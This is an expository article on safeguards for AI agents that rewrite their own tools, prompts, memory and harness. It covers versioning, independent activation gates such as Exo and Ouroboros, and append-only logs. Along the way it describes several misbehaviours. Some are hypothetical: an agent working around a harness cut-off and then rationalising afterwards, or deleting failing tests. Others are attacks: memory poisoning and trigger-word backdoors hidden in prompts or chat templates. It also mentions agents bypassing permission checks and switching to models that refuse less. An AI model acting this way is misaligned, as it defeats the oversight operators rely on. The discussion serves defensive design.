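# Version control, deployment gates and logs as safeguards for AI agents that modify their own tools

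## Agents that modify their own tools, and the case for three safeguards

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it act, for example by reading files, running commands or sending messages. Some agents can also rewrite parts of that program. They write themselves new tools, edit their starting instructions, store procedures for later use and, in the most far-reaching systems, change the code that runs them. Software engineers have long managed frequently changing code by keeping earlier versions, testing changes before putting them into use, and logging what the running system does. Applied to agents, these practices provide three safeguards: version control for every change the agent writes, a gate between trying a change and using it, and a log of everything the agent does and says.

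### The model and its harness

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input, and in most agents the weights do not change afterward. The model cannot open a file by itself, so a surrounding program, the harness, carries out such actions. The harness assembles an input from the standing instructions (the prompt), the task, descriptions of the available tools and the history so far. The model's output often contains a request, such as a search for a certain word. The harness runs the search, appends the result to the history and calls the model again. This loop can repeat hundreds of times before the task ends. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for programming work.

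Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, divide the harness into four editable parts. One manages how much of the history the model sees. Another controls the loop, for instance by stopping it when the agent repeats a failing command. A third turns the model's output into commands and file edits, and a fourth checks the work before the agent stops. *How good is your harness?*, a statistical analysis of scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (a benchmark of command-line tasks), found that choosing the best harness improves scores about as much as choosing the best model. Changes to the harness can therefore make an agent better at its job without a new model, as Wang (2026) points out in *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?*, but they can also make it worse.

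Agent-written artefacts are files that an agent writes and that shape its later behaviour. They include tools, prompts, memory notes, harness code and skills, which are stored procedures, in text or code, that the agent retrieves and follows. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the agent from the program it is working on, so writing code does not by itself count as self-modification. For example, an agent that fixes a bug in a customer's software modifies itself if it also stores a rule for fixing such bugs and follows that rule later.

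In their notation, the agent at round *t* is A(t) = (S, H, θ), where S stands for stored assets such as memory, skills and tools, H for the harness and the organisation of the work, and θ for the weights. Experience on a task leads to a candidate for the next round, and much of the safety question concerns the test that candidate must pass. If it passes, it becomes A(t+1); otherwise A(t+1) is the same as A(t).

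Changes to an agent are much easier to review and undo when its weights, θ, stay fixed, as they usually do. A person can compare two versions of a prompt or tool line by line because they are text, but can't do the same with two sets of weights, each made up of billions of numbers. Reverting weights is also less precise. As Zhou and colleagues note, restoring an earlier checkpoint removes every change made since, whereas an operator can often withdraw a single bad memory or harness edit on its own.

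### From proof to measurement

The idea of a self-improving machine is older than language models. *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026) traces it to I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design better machines, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2008 used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that applies its intelligence to the machinery that produces it.

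The strictest form of the idea is in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), which describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows of its environment, and a utility function, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its running time. A proof searcher then generates pairs of candidate rewrites and proofs until it proves that carrying out a rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The program then carries out that rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too. Leaving the code alone includes the option of searching further for something better, so a rewrite that passes is the best one available, given the axioms and the resources.

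Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. Schmidhuber acknowledged that the machine must therefore ignore improvements whose benefit it cannot prove, and that with limited time and memory it will ignore many more. Requiring proof is impractical for agents built on language models, because whether a new search tool helps depends on how the particular trained model responds to it, and nobody has axioms for that. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, called proof of benefit "impossible in practice" for most changes and used benchmark scores instead.

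Relative to its axioms, a Gödel machine never adopts a harmful change, so it has little need for an undo function. An agent that judges changes by trial and measurement will sometimes adopt a harmful one, and its operators then need to find it and restore the version that preceded it. Proof still has a narrower use. *Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF* (Wang and Akella, 2026) describes a harness in which the agent writes policies for its own execution and a verifier proves that each policy satisfies specified rules before it loads. The proof does not show whether the policy is beneficial.

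In an early result on the empirical route, from April 2025, *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) had a coding agent try to improve its own Python code over fifteen rounds. In each round, the newest version worked through a set of benchmark tasks, and its results went into an archive of all versions so far. The best version in the archive then reviewed these results, chose an improvement and implemented it to produce the next version. The best version was the one with the highest utility score, which was based half on task success, a quarter on low cost and a quarter on speed, with a penalty for running out of time. The weights of the underlying models, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changed.

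On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, the success rate rose unevenly from 17% to 53%. Version 12 solved 44% of the tasks, version 13 solved 27% and version 14 solved 53%, though chance will account for part of the swing on so small a set. The agent started with a tool that could only overwrite whole files, and it soon wrote others that change a few lines at a time. In the ninth round it built a tool for finding where a given name is defined in the code. Robeyns and colleagues remark that this tool perhaps took advantage of the test projects being mostly in Python. The run cost about 7,000 dollars. In a separate run on mathematics and science questions, which the models already answered well on their own, the agent improved little.

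Those figures are dated, but later systems still gain from the same kind of loop. In *Self-Harness* (2026), an agent looks for patterns in its own failures, proposes small harness edits and keeps an edit only after regression testing. On held-out tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, the pass rate rose from 40.5% to 61.9% with MiniMax M2.5, from 23.8% to 38.1% with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and from 42.9% to 57.1% with GLM-5.

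By late 2026 such systems are common in research and, in a milder form, in products. Zhou and colleagues collected 108 methods by which coding agents change themselves: two from 2023, six from 2024, 25 from 2025 and 75 from 2026 up to September. Only 14 of the 108 mainly change the weights. The collection is curated, so it shows where researchers are working but is weak evidence of how well the methods work. The survey also lists 14 products. Most of them retain memory notes or skills, three change the harness, and none has documented weight changes based on a user's own project.

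*Prime Agent*, by Karten, Zhang and Thomas, describes a harness whose prompts, skills, memory and sub-agents (helper agents that the main agent calls) should adapt to what the agent learns while running. The best-known coding agents are more conservative. Claude Code stores memory notes for itself, but Wang and Akella observe that both it and Codex still run on execution rules chosen by their developers, such as when the harness condenses a long history.

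### A search tool that became faster

Suppose a firm uses an agent to answer staff questions from an archive of 9,000 contracts. The agent's search tool opens every contract for every query, which takes forty seconds. The agent writes a replacement that builds an index once and then answers each query from it in under a second. To build the index quickly, the new code skips any document that takes longer than five seconds to convert into text. This leaves about 300 scanned contracts out of the index. The tool reports no error, and its lists of results are only slightly shorter than before.

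A version is a recorded, restorable state of everything that determines how the agent behaves. If version 41 has the old tool and version 42 has the new one, the diff is the exact difference between them, perhaps sixty lines, one of which sets the five-second limit. A commit is a diff recorded in the version history with its author, time and message. Here the author is the agent and the message is "Index contracts to speed up search". Version 42 descends from 41, which descends from 40, and that chain is its lineage.

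The missing contracts are a regression, which means that something that used to work now works less well or fails after a change. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* treats protection against regressions as the main purpose of testing an agent, ahead of recording small improvements. A gate is a check that a proposed change must pass before it becomes active, and something outside the agent has to enforce it. A gate that only timed the two tools would approve version 42, but one that ran old queries under both versions and compared the lists could stop it, if the queries covered some of the scanned contracts.

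Suppose version 42 passes and is put into use, a step called activation. Nine days later, an employee asks which contracts carry a penalty for late delivery. The agent finds only eleven of the thirteen and emails the list to a client. When someone notices, a rollback makes version 41 active again, and the next search finds all thirteen. The rollback doesn't undo the email, which is an external effect, meaning a result outside the versioned system.

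An event log and a transcript remain from that day. The harness, the program surrounding the agent, wrote the event log, which has timestamped entries for the query, the eleven results, the email and the earlier activation of version 42. If the log is append-only, new entries can be added but old ones can't be changed or deleted. The transcript is the text of the conversation and includes the agent's sentence "I searched all contracts". The commit message gives speed as the reason for the rewrite. That may be the real reason, but the harness may also have begun to cut off slow tools, in which case the agent may have rewritten the tool to get around the cut-off and come up with speed as a reason afterwards. The message would then be a post-hoc rationalisation, a plausible reason that had no part in the decision. The diff can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because it would look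 the same in both cases.

### The argument in six premises

Most of the literature gives only part of the case for the safeguards. Robeyns and colleagues named two protections for their agent: people can observe everything it does, and safety tests could be added to the benchmark that each version faces before it produces the next. Zhou and colleagues describe products that treat a lasting change to an agent much like a change to software, with a proposal, review, commit, monitoring and, if needed, reversal. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) lets an agent revise its own operating rules but makes a revision permanent only after evidence supports it, and claims that this makes adaptation auditable and reversible. Stated in full, the combined argument needs six premises.

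1. Everything that shapes the agent's behaviour is under version control. For the contract agent this covers the search tool, and also the index, the prompt, the memory notes and the identity of the model.
2. No change takes effect except through a gate that the agent does not control. The agent may write version 42. It cannot activate it.
3. The gate catches bad changes. Among its checks is one in which the missing contracts show up.
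4. Operators can undo whatever slips through. Going back to version 41 restores the full search, and they can put right what version 42 did in the meantime.
5. The record of the agent's actions is complete and beyond its reach. Every query, result, email and activation is in the log, and the agent has no means of changing an entry.
6. The recorded reasons are the real ones. If the commit message gives speed as the reason, then speed is why the agent rewrote the tool.

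With these three safeguards, self-modification is traceable and reversible. Traceable means that an investigator can start from a piece of behaviour, such as the short list of contracts, and find the change that caused it, when that change went live, what it led to and why the agent made it. Reversible means that the operators can restore the earlier behaviour and repair the consequences.

The two parts of the conclusion, that mistakes can be traced and that they can be reversed, depend on different premises. Tracing requires the version history, the log, the recorded reasons and assurance that no change was made by another route. Reversal requires the same history and assurance, because operators can only restore a recorded state, and it also requires the power to undo changes. The gate reduces the number of mistakes by catching bad changes before they go live. Without it, each mistake might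 still be traceable and reversible, but operators would be constantly tracing and reversing mistakes, and every bad change could have effects, such as sending an email, before they reversed it.

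## What has to be recorded for a version of an agent to be complete

The firm with the contract agent can return to version 41 only if it has kept everything that made that version behave as it did. Most developers use git to record versions of their code, but code is only part of what determines an agent's behaviour. In *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 355 papers, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) attribute that behaviour to programs, configurations and tool interfaces acting together, and warn that changing a prompt, a model or an interface can disrupt behaviour that a team had already accepted.

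### Eight components

A complete version can be written as a tuple, an ordered list of components:

V = (C, P, T, K, M, A, R, L)

| Component | In the contract agent |
|---|---|
| C, harness code | the loop that calls the model, and any time limit on slow tools |
| P, prompts | the standing instructions and tool descriptions |
| T, tools | the search tool with its five-second limit |
| K, skills | a stored procedure for questions about penalties |
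| M, memory | notes from earlier work, and the index of contracts |
| A, permissions | which archives the agent may read, and whether it may send email |
| R, runtime settings | library versions, and the temperature (how much chance enters the model's choice of words) |
| L, model identifier | the exact release of the model |

The tuple divides the notation of Zhou and colleagues more finely. It also replaces the weights, θ, with the model's name, because a firm that rents a model over the internet never holds the weights.

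Commercial platforms already version some of these items. Anthropic's *Define your agent*, a documentation page for agents that the company hosts, describes a configuration that includes the model, the system prompt, the tools with their permission policy, and the skills, but has no field for memory. The configuration's version number starts at 1 and increases whenever an update changes something, and operators can list every version. An agent that delegates to helper agents keeps the helper versions it started with until someone updates it. Microsoft's Foundry platform also creates a new version, which cannot be changed, each time a customer edits a voice agent's definition.

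### The same code with a different model

*EvoAgent* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested one harness, built for a foreign trade assistant, with three models. On 172 test questions, GPT-5.2's answers scored about 28% higher with the harness than without it, while those of GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored lower. This was a single run with GPT-5.2 as the judge, so the sizes of these differences are unreliable. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* reports a similar case. Anthropic had added resets to a harness to deal with a behavior of an earlier model, but the behavior was gone in Claude Opus 4.5 and the resets were "just overhead".

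Testing does not reliably reveal that an agent's model has been swapped. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) replaced an agent's declared model and changed nothing else. When the two models were of similar ability, rule-based scoring accepted all of the substitute's answers. In one pair, it accepted 100% of the substitute's answers but only 92.8% of the declared model's. When a substitute was less than a quarter of the declared model's size, 85.6% of its answers were still acceptable.

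The record has to include the model identifier, but this is its weakest entry, because the provider controls the name and the customer can't check what runs behind it. Even the careful record in *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark study of deployed agents, is incomplete. It lists random seeds and exact fingerprints of the source code, but not the temperature, because nobody retained the provider's default settings. It also has no confirmed link between the recorded model names and publicly available models. For an agent on a rented model, premise 1 can hold only as far as the provider's disclosure goes.

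### The same code with an edited memory file

Suppose the contract agent writes itself a note that contracts signed before 2015 have expired and don't need to be searched, but some of them are still in force. From then on, its lists leave out contracts they should include, even though the tool, the prompt and the model haven't changed and the repository has no new commit.

Attackers can steer an agent by planting records in its memory. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack, AgentPoison, in which a later query containing a trigger phrase retrieves the planted records, and these steer the agent toward the attacker's chosen action. In another attack, MINJA, the attacker has no access to the memory and only sends queries, which lead the agent to write the malicious records itself.

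### Identifying a version by its content

A content hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit hash from a file of any length. Identical files always have the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. To identify a whole agent, a program hashes each component, lists the hashes in a manifest and then hashes the manifest. If two manifest hashes differ, comparing the manifests line by line shows which components changed. *AgentHub* (2025) proposes a public registry of agents that stores each manifest under its hash and ties test results to that hash, so that results for one version can't be mistaken for results for another.

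Su and colleagues tested how much this adds. They altered the model, the system prompt, the tool specification, the retrieved documents, the software libraries and the program that edits the output, one at a time. They scored 7,560 answers across three pairs of models and three random seeds. Rule-based scoring accepted 88.6% of the answers from altered agents, and GPT-5-nano, acting as a judge, accepted 94.1%. Comparing hashes exposed every altered agent, as expected, because every altered component was on the manifest.

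The hashes still matched after two changes to things that the manifest did not cover. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed a third of the outputs, and inserting an instruction into the chat template, the pattern that wraps each message before it reaches the model, changed 77.5% of them. A reworded prompt and a minor library update changed the hashes but none of the decisions. A hash comparison therefore detects every change to an item on the manifest, harmless or not, and no others.

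Su and colleagues also prove a limit on how well testing can detect an altered agent. Let ε be the average distance between the original and altered agents' answers on the test questions, where 0 means that both give the same answers with the same probabilities. If a test looks at N answers, its rate of flagging the altered agent can exceed its rate of flagging the original by at most Nε. When ε is zero, the test can't distinguish the two agents however many answers it looks at, even if they behave very differently on other questions. In an experiment, the researchers hid a malicious instruction in the prompt that took effect only when a trigger word appeared. The altered agent, running on Qwen2.5-7B, made the same decisions as the original on ordinary tasks, but 81% of its answers to 58 questions containing the trigger were harmful. The prompt's hash revealed the change, but when they hid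 a similar instruction in the chat template, neither the tests nor the hashes detected it.

Some designs deliberately leave memory out of the manifest. *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (2026) computes an agent's identity hash from a fixed set of fields and proves that no sequence of updates to its learned memory can change the hash. This makes sense if the agent is meant to keep its identity while it learns, but it doesn't help an investigator, because the contract agent would have the same hash before and after its note about 2015.

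### Lineage and authorship

Each git commit contains the hash of the commit before it, so the hash of the newest version identifies its entire history. Rewriting an old commit changes the hash of every later one. Hash chaining protects logs in the same way.

Authorship is less secure, because the committing program fills in a commit's author field and an agent may be working under its user's account. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a stronger arrangement for memory notes. The host program holds separate cryptographic keys for the user, the agent and any outside tool allowed to write to memory, and signs each note with its author's key. This arrangement is only as trustworthy as the host, so it fails if the agent can access the keys.

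### Why memory is harder to version than code

An agent's code changes at a few deliberate moments, but the agent may write memory notes at any point in its work. In EvoAgent, a skill changes only after the user confirms the change. The agent's memory tool, however, can write to long-term memory at the user's request, and a helper agent that reviews finished sessions can also write to it. Each user also has a separate memory, so the same program is a different agent for each user.

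A note's effect also depends on the other notes in memory. When an agent has many notes, a search step selects a few for each task, so adding one note can push an unchanged note out of the selection. A full record therefore needs the search method and its index along with the notes. *ChronoMem* (2026) keeps a version history of snapshots of the entire memory and supports rollback to a numbered version or to a state that the user describes in words.

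Finally, notes often contain personal information that someone may later have to delete, which is harder when the history keeps every earlier version. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes an agent that removed a personal identifier from a file and then copied the identifier into the change-log entry about the removal.

### What revisions to skills do

*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, finds that many skill libraries are still static. In these libraries, people write a skill once, rarely version it, and do little to link it to the runs that would show whether it works. Public repositories are a better source, since git keeps the history of skill files alongside the history of the code.

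*Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,500 repositories containing 7,959 skill files and reconstructed the files' histories. At least 3,159 of the files (about 40%), in 856 repositories, had more than one version. The median gap between versions was under three days. Of the 2,608 skills whose first and last texts differed, 55% had gained or lost a rule or a step in a procedure, while 14% had changed only in their prose. An AI agent or bot had left a signature on 37.6% of the commits that revised skills and on 40.5% of other commits in the same repositories. The true shares may be higher, because an agent that commits under a person's account without a signature was counted as a person.

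Commits that revised a skill also changed a harness configuration file 23.0% of the time, compared with 18.5% for other commits of similar size in the same repository. The history of a single skill file can therefore leave out part of what changed.

To test how revising a skill changes behaviour, Wang and colleagues selected rules that revisions had added and that named a specific command, file path or identifier. For each rule, a language model wrote a request that needed the rule but didn't mention it. Sixteen open-weight models answered 300 such requests with the old skill and with the new one, and a program checked the answers for the required text. Compliance was 41 percentage points higher on average with the new skill.

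In the controls, adding only the new rule to the old skill produced about two thirds of this gain, while adding unrelated text of the same length had no detectable effect. Adding a sentence that named the command also helped, but stating the rule added 15 points more. Removing a rule lowered compliance with it by 27 to 33 points on the eight models tested. A one-line edit to a text file can therefore change an agent's behavior, just as an edit to its code can.

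The effects were smaller when agents had to carry out the work. On 80 tasks in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the repository), four agents took the required action 23 percentage points more often with the new skill. The gain was 12 points when they had to decide whether to open the skill, as in real products. Human judges who didn't know which version had produced the work found 10 points more correct results across three agents, though the 6-point gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone could be due to chance. Every task needed the new rule, whereas the researchers estimate that only about a quarter of later commits in a skill's area do. The sample also contains few prohibitions and permission rules, which matter most for safety but which a text search can't grade.

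Copying a skill from one project to another often breaks its link to the original. *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,463 skills from a public registry with 23,199 from developers' own repositories and found 3,709 copies by matching names and text. Among the 2,462 copies concerned with software engineering, 53% never changed after adoption, and 40% of those missed at least one later update to the original. Where both the copy and the original had changed, 62% of the copies diverged without incorporating the original's update. Some adopters also deleted the licence and authorship details, which would have shown where the skill came from.

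### Rules that outlast the failures behind them

Developers add to skills much more than they remove. In the skills without a known source in the registry, Gao and colleagues counted 6.1 additions for every removal. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi asks what happens to such rules once the failure that prompted them has passed. The study covers one personal repository, used for job applications, language study and household administration, which three AI tools edited daily for six weeks. Every repeatable failure had to be logged with its fix and the reason for the fix. The rule text grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. A manual clean-up cut it by a third, but it then began to grow again.

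The log has 118 failures, 48 of which involved outdated documentation. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recreated five failures, each in two copies of the repository, one from just before the fix and one with only the fix added, and ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 three times on each copy. The agent completed four of the five tasks. One of those four required it to add a skill and update the skill counts elsewhere. The fix was an automatic check. Without it, the agent left a wrong count in all three runs, and with it, the agent left none in the two runs it finished. In the other three completed tasks, the original failure didn't occur in any run, with or without the fix.

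This is weaker evidence for obsolete rules than it sounds. In one of those three tasks, both copies had a written rule against the same mistake. In another, the agent never came close to running the dangerous command that the fix was meant to block. Only one task removed a written rule and then put the agent in the situation the rule was for, and it did so three times.

Wang and colleagues found that older and newer models gained about equally from an added rule, but their rules mostly supplied facts that a model can't guess, such as the path of a project's index file. This result is compatible with other rules expiring. A better model may stop quoting outdated decisions without a rule against it, yet still need a rule that gives the file's path. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model version made each rule necessary, along with a date for testing the rule again. Few developers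 do anything like this now, and only 0.4% of commit subjects in Wang and colleagues' data name a model version. If every version of the agent included its model identifier, that information would be recorded without extra effort.

### Fewer things to change, or a fuller record

A complete version is easier to record when the agent can change less. EvoAgent keeps the weights, the tool code and the logic that assembles the model's input fixed, and confines self-improvement to the user's profile, memory and skills. The agent can't write to a skill directly. It submits a proposal, the user sees every file the proposal would alter, and the server applies exactly the stored proposal once the user confirms. If the skill has changed in the meantime, the server rejects the proposal.

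The server keeps one previous version of each skill, which is enough if the user notices a mistake before the next change. It would not have helped the firm with the contract agent if the agent had revised its search procedure twice in the nine days before anyone noticed. A skill can also name plugins for the harness to load, so changing a skill can change which tools the agent has.

Zep, a company that sells memory systems for agents, instead keeps everything. In its product, which Chalef and colleagues describe, language models compile skills from records of past tasks, and only successes that a person or system other than the agent has confirmed can support a new skill. Each version of a skill is permanent, and each part cites the events that support it. Restoring an old version creates a new one, so the history includes the restoration. When someone deletes a source record, every skill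 that cites it immediately becomes unavailable, which partly reconciles permanent versions with the duty to delete.

Zep's history is far more useful to an investigator, who can trace a doubtful step in a procedure to the task that suggested it. But it covers only one component of the tuple, the skills, and not the harness or model that follows them. Neither company has tested whether its version history helps anyone find or repair a mistake. Zep's experiments measure whether skills raise pass rates (they did, by 4.5 to 18.8 points for three weaker models, on tasks a stronger model had already attempted), and EvoAgent's 55 tests of its proposal mechanism check only that it works as designed.

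### Whether a change was good, and why the agent made it

For version 42 of the contract agent, a complete history would contain the sixty changed lines, the time of the change and the account that made it, but it would not show that 300 contracts had dropped out of the index. Someone would have to run both versions to find that out, as Wang and colleagues did with their skills. They found failures that were not apparent from the text of the rules. In 20% of the combinations of a rule and a model, the new rule made the prompt longer with no detectable gain in compliance, and in 5% compliance fell.

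The purpose of a change is even harder to recover. Wang and colleagues had three language models sort 6,957 commits by intent, for instance into corrections and added content. Agreement with a human annotator was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they reported the human's labels for a sample of 120 instead. They also note that a maintainer may revise a skill because of a new model without mentioning the model. The history preserves whatever reason the author wrote down, but readers can't confirm from it that the reason is true.

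## Separating the right to propose a change from the right to activate it

Premise 2 concerns who can activate a new version more than how good the tests are. The firm with the contract agent could have excellent tests for new search tools and still have no gate if the agent runs the tests itself, reads the results and, if they look good, copies version 42 over version 41. Nothing would stop the agent from deleting a test that keeps failing, or from copying the file without running any tests.

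Many software teams already prevent the author of a change from activating it alone. Any developer can propose a change to the shared code, but the server blocks the merge until a colleague approves it.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows why activation is the step to control. Two coding agents find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and keeps nothing. The other stores it as a skill, gets a high score for the task and reuses it in later work, so its mistake lasts beyond the first task.

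Even an honest agent's judgment of whether its change worked is a poor substitute for an outside decision. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, 211 of the 383 proposals that failed a replay of earlier cases had fixed the failure that prompted them but made something else worse.

### Who counts as an independent approver

The contract agent could ask three helper agents to review version 42 and report that all three approved. If it wrote their instructions, it has in effect approved its own work. To prevent this, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, judge an approver's independence by who ultimately controls it, whatever its name or process number. In their design, a candidate's report on itself may serve as evidence, but the candidate cannot activate itself, and approvals from reviewers it controls don't count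 as independent.

The design assumes that the agent is hostile. The agent may have rewritten its planner, memory rules and policy code, and it may present old credentials or crash the program that coordinates the change. Zhu and Wang's proofs therefore assume that the agent cannot reach the registry of versions, the record of who holds which permissions or the program that lets actions through. Their prototype doesn't fully meet this condition, because it works from a fixed list of who controls whom and does not verify callers' identities.

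### Exo's two layers

*Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness built around this separation. An agent on Exo can rewrite its harness mid-task, which creates two dangers. A faulty edit can disable both the agent and the code it needs to diagnose and repair the fault. An edit can also erase the history, including the record of what the agent has already tried.

Exo has an editable layer, called the executor, and a protected layer. The executor contains the tools, the prompts, the rules for choosing which part of the history the model sees, the memory search, and the procedures the agent uses to decide when to change itself. The protected layer holds the history, a file store that keeps old versions, the credentials, the sandbox controls, and the guardian, a program that determines whether a new executor goes live. The division resembles an operating system, where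 a kernel controls the machine and ordinary programs run on top of it. The core runtime, which includes the protected layer, has about 20,000 lines of code, and the starting executor has about 1,000.

The executor's source files sit in the sandbox, so the agent can edit them with its usual tools. After an edit, it calls a tool that requests a replacement. The guardian, which runs independently of the executor, builds the edited files into a runnable program. If this candidate passes the guardian's check, the guardian activates it and the task continues under the new executor. If not, the old executor stays. The history records the request and the outcome in both cases.

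### Two rules and a proof

Krentsel and colleagues write the system's state at step *t* as s(t) = (d(t), e(t), π(t)), where d is the durable data (history, memory and other stored files), e is the sandbox and π is the active executor. The executor chooses an operation, and a protected mechanism K carries it out and produces the next state.

The storage rule requires the history, H(d), to be append-only, meaning that H(d(t)) must be a prefix of H(d(t+1)) at every step. Memory notes and other files may change, but the store must keep their earlier versions.

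The replacement rule covers what happens when the agent asks to install a candidate π′. The guardian G looks at the candidate and the current state and returns 1 or 0:

π(t+1) = π′ if G(s(t), π′) = 1, and π(t+1) = π(t) otherwise.

The storage rule survives any sequence of self-edits if the starting state satisfies the rule, every operation affecting protected data goes through K, and K permits only operations that preserve the rule. The proof is a short induction. If the rule holds at step *t*, it also holds at step *t*+1, because whatever the executor requests next goes through K. Since the rule holds at the start, it holds after any finite number of steps, including those that replace the executor. The proof does not depend on how the executor chooses its edits, so it covers a careless or hostile executor as well as a good one.

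A similar argument applies to the executors. Suppose every candidate the guardian accepts has a property C. If the first executor has C, then every later one has C when the guardian installs it, because each step either keeps the current executor or installs a candidate that the guardian accepted.

### What the proof leaves open

The mathematics is easy, but the guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. The hardest to meet is that every operation on protected data goes through K. Direct access to the storage would violate this assumption, as would an administrator's unrestricted power to delete. Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge that Exo's own development configuration, which leaves much of the system writable, does not enforce the restrictions. A team that experiments in that configuration and then deploys the same agent unchanged does not get the guarantee, even though it uses the same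 architecture.

Property C also guarantees only what the guardian checks. By default, Exo's guardian checks that the candidate builds. Version 42 of the contract agent would pass because the line that skips slow documents doesn't stop it from building. C holds at installation but doesn't guarantee good behaviour afterwards. A search tool that finds every contract today could start to miss some when the firm adds slower files.

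The replacement rule applies to the executor, but the agent can update its memory and act in the sandbox without asking the guardian. If the contract agent ran on Exo and wrote its mistaken note about contracts signed before 2015, its answers would change without any replacement request. Exo would keep the earlier version of the memory, which would help anyone who investigates later, but the change would still have bypassed the gate.

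The proof also doesn't show that the agent will keep working. An accepted executor might hang, so something else needs the authority to stop it and start a fallback.

Krentsel and colleagues suggest stronger guardians, such as a language model that inspects the new code, a trial in a copy of the environment, or a person who sees the proposal with its supporting evidence. They would let the agent propose new tests as failures appear, but would require independent authorisation for any change to the acceptance criteria. An agent that can loosen those criteria controls the gate, even if it never activates a change itself. A gate can also get worse without any interference. Gong and colleagues warn that an evaluator's blind spots may grow from round to round if developers revise it using outputs that it selected earlier.

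### How Ouroboros reviews its own commits

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent of the same name that rewrites its own tools, prompts and core code. Its gate requires much more than a successful build. A launcher and a supervisor outside the agent's repository start and stop the system, and the owner sets one of three modes. "Light" blocks all edits to the repository, "advanced" allows ordinary edits but protects the files that govern the agent, and "pro" allows edits to the protected files too, subject to review.

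A proposed commit then goes through these steps:

1. Automatic checks look at the version number, the size of the code and the boundaries around private data.
2. The program takes a fingerprint of the diff.
3. A panel of language models reviews the diff against the agent's constitution, a document of principles that stays in its context at all times. If too few reviewers take part to make a quorum, the result cannot count as a clean pass.
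4. The program takes the fingerprint again and aborts the commit if it has changed.

Without the second fingerprint, the agent could submit a harmless diff and alter it while the reviewers were reading. The owner can also turn on a review of the whole repository, which may reveal damage that a reviewer could not see from the changed lines alone. Ouroboros skips this review in the cheaper "low" setting.

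Some controls work even if the review fails. The operator can stop every process by sending the command /panic over a separate, authenticated channel. The supervisor acts on the command before the agent handles the message, so the agent cannot argue or delay. The spending limit is also enforced outside the agent. Ouroboros treats a switch to another model as a configuration change that must leave an audit record, because an agent that picks its own model could move to one that refuses less, with no visible difference to its users.

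However, the code that runs the review is in the same repository that the agent rewrites. Ouroboros protects this code by guarding the governing files and by requiring a review of the plan before changes to the limits of review. In "pro" mode, a panel that approved a weaker review process would reduce the power of every later panel. Exo's check is weaker than Ouroboros's, but its gate is more independent because its guardian is entirely outside the layer that the agent edits.

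The agent has already changed how it reviews itself. Its in-depth self-reviews kept aborting, apparently because a model was unavailable. The agent found that the material was actually too long for the model's context, and it replaced the code that assembles the material. The new code ranks files by how central they are to the program and fits the selection to the available space. The repair was useful, but it also determines which files a self-review leaves out.

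### The 161-day deployment

The longest-running public instance of Ouroboros, called Hope, has been changing its own code since February 2026 while talking to people by web chat, voice, email and four other channels. About 3,600 people had taken part by 6 August. They could report faults and suggest changes, but the agent decided which to pursue. For example, when users noticed that it sometimes sent the same message twice, the agent traced the fault and added a check for exact duplicates.

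Over those 161 days, Razzhigaev and colleagues report 1,085 self-modification commits, or nearly seven a day. The agent wrote 94.2% of commits. The reviewers considered 1,522 attempted self-edits and recently blocked 63.5% of them. The models cost about $110,600 over the period.

The block rate shows that the reviewers do reject changes, but it is hard to conclude much else from it. If the same rate had applied throughout, only about 556 of the 1,522 attempts would have passed, roughly half the number of commits. Either the reviewers blocked a much smaller share of attempts in the early months, or many commits reached the repository without being among the counted attempts. An agent may also submit the same change several times, fixing one objection each time, so nearly every change could eventually pass despite a high block rate. The rate also doesn't measure how many of the blocked changes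 were harmful, or how many harmful ones passed.

In the most serious incident, nearly all of a working copy vanished before anyone had committed it. The deletion triggered an existing rescue mechanism, which ran before an operator reset the agent. A gate on commits can't prevent this kind of loss, because deleting uncommitted files requires no commit. Razzhigaev and colleagues use the case to argue that the agent's means of preserving its work may evolve, but that the supervisor must keep the power to halt, replace or roll back the system. They found no recorded episode in which the agent resisted a shutdown.

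All of this evidence comes from the people who built Ouroboros and concerns one lineage. Nobody ran the same agent without the review, so we don't know how many failures the review prevented. Razzhigaev and colleagues also concede that the reviewers, being language models, may share the agent's blind spots. If a model tends to overlook scanned documents when it writes a search tool, a similar model may overlook them when it reviews one, and adding more such models to the panel would help little.

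### An agent that replaced its own model

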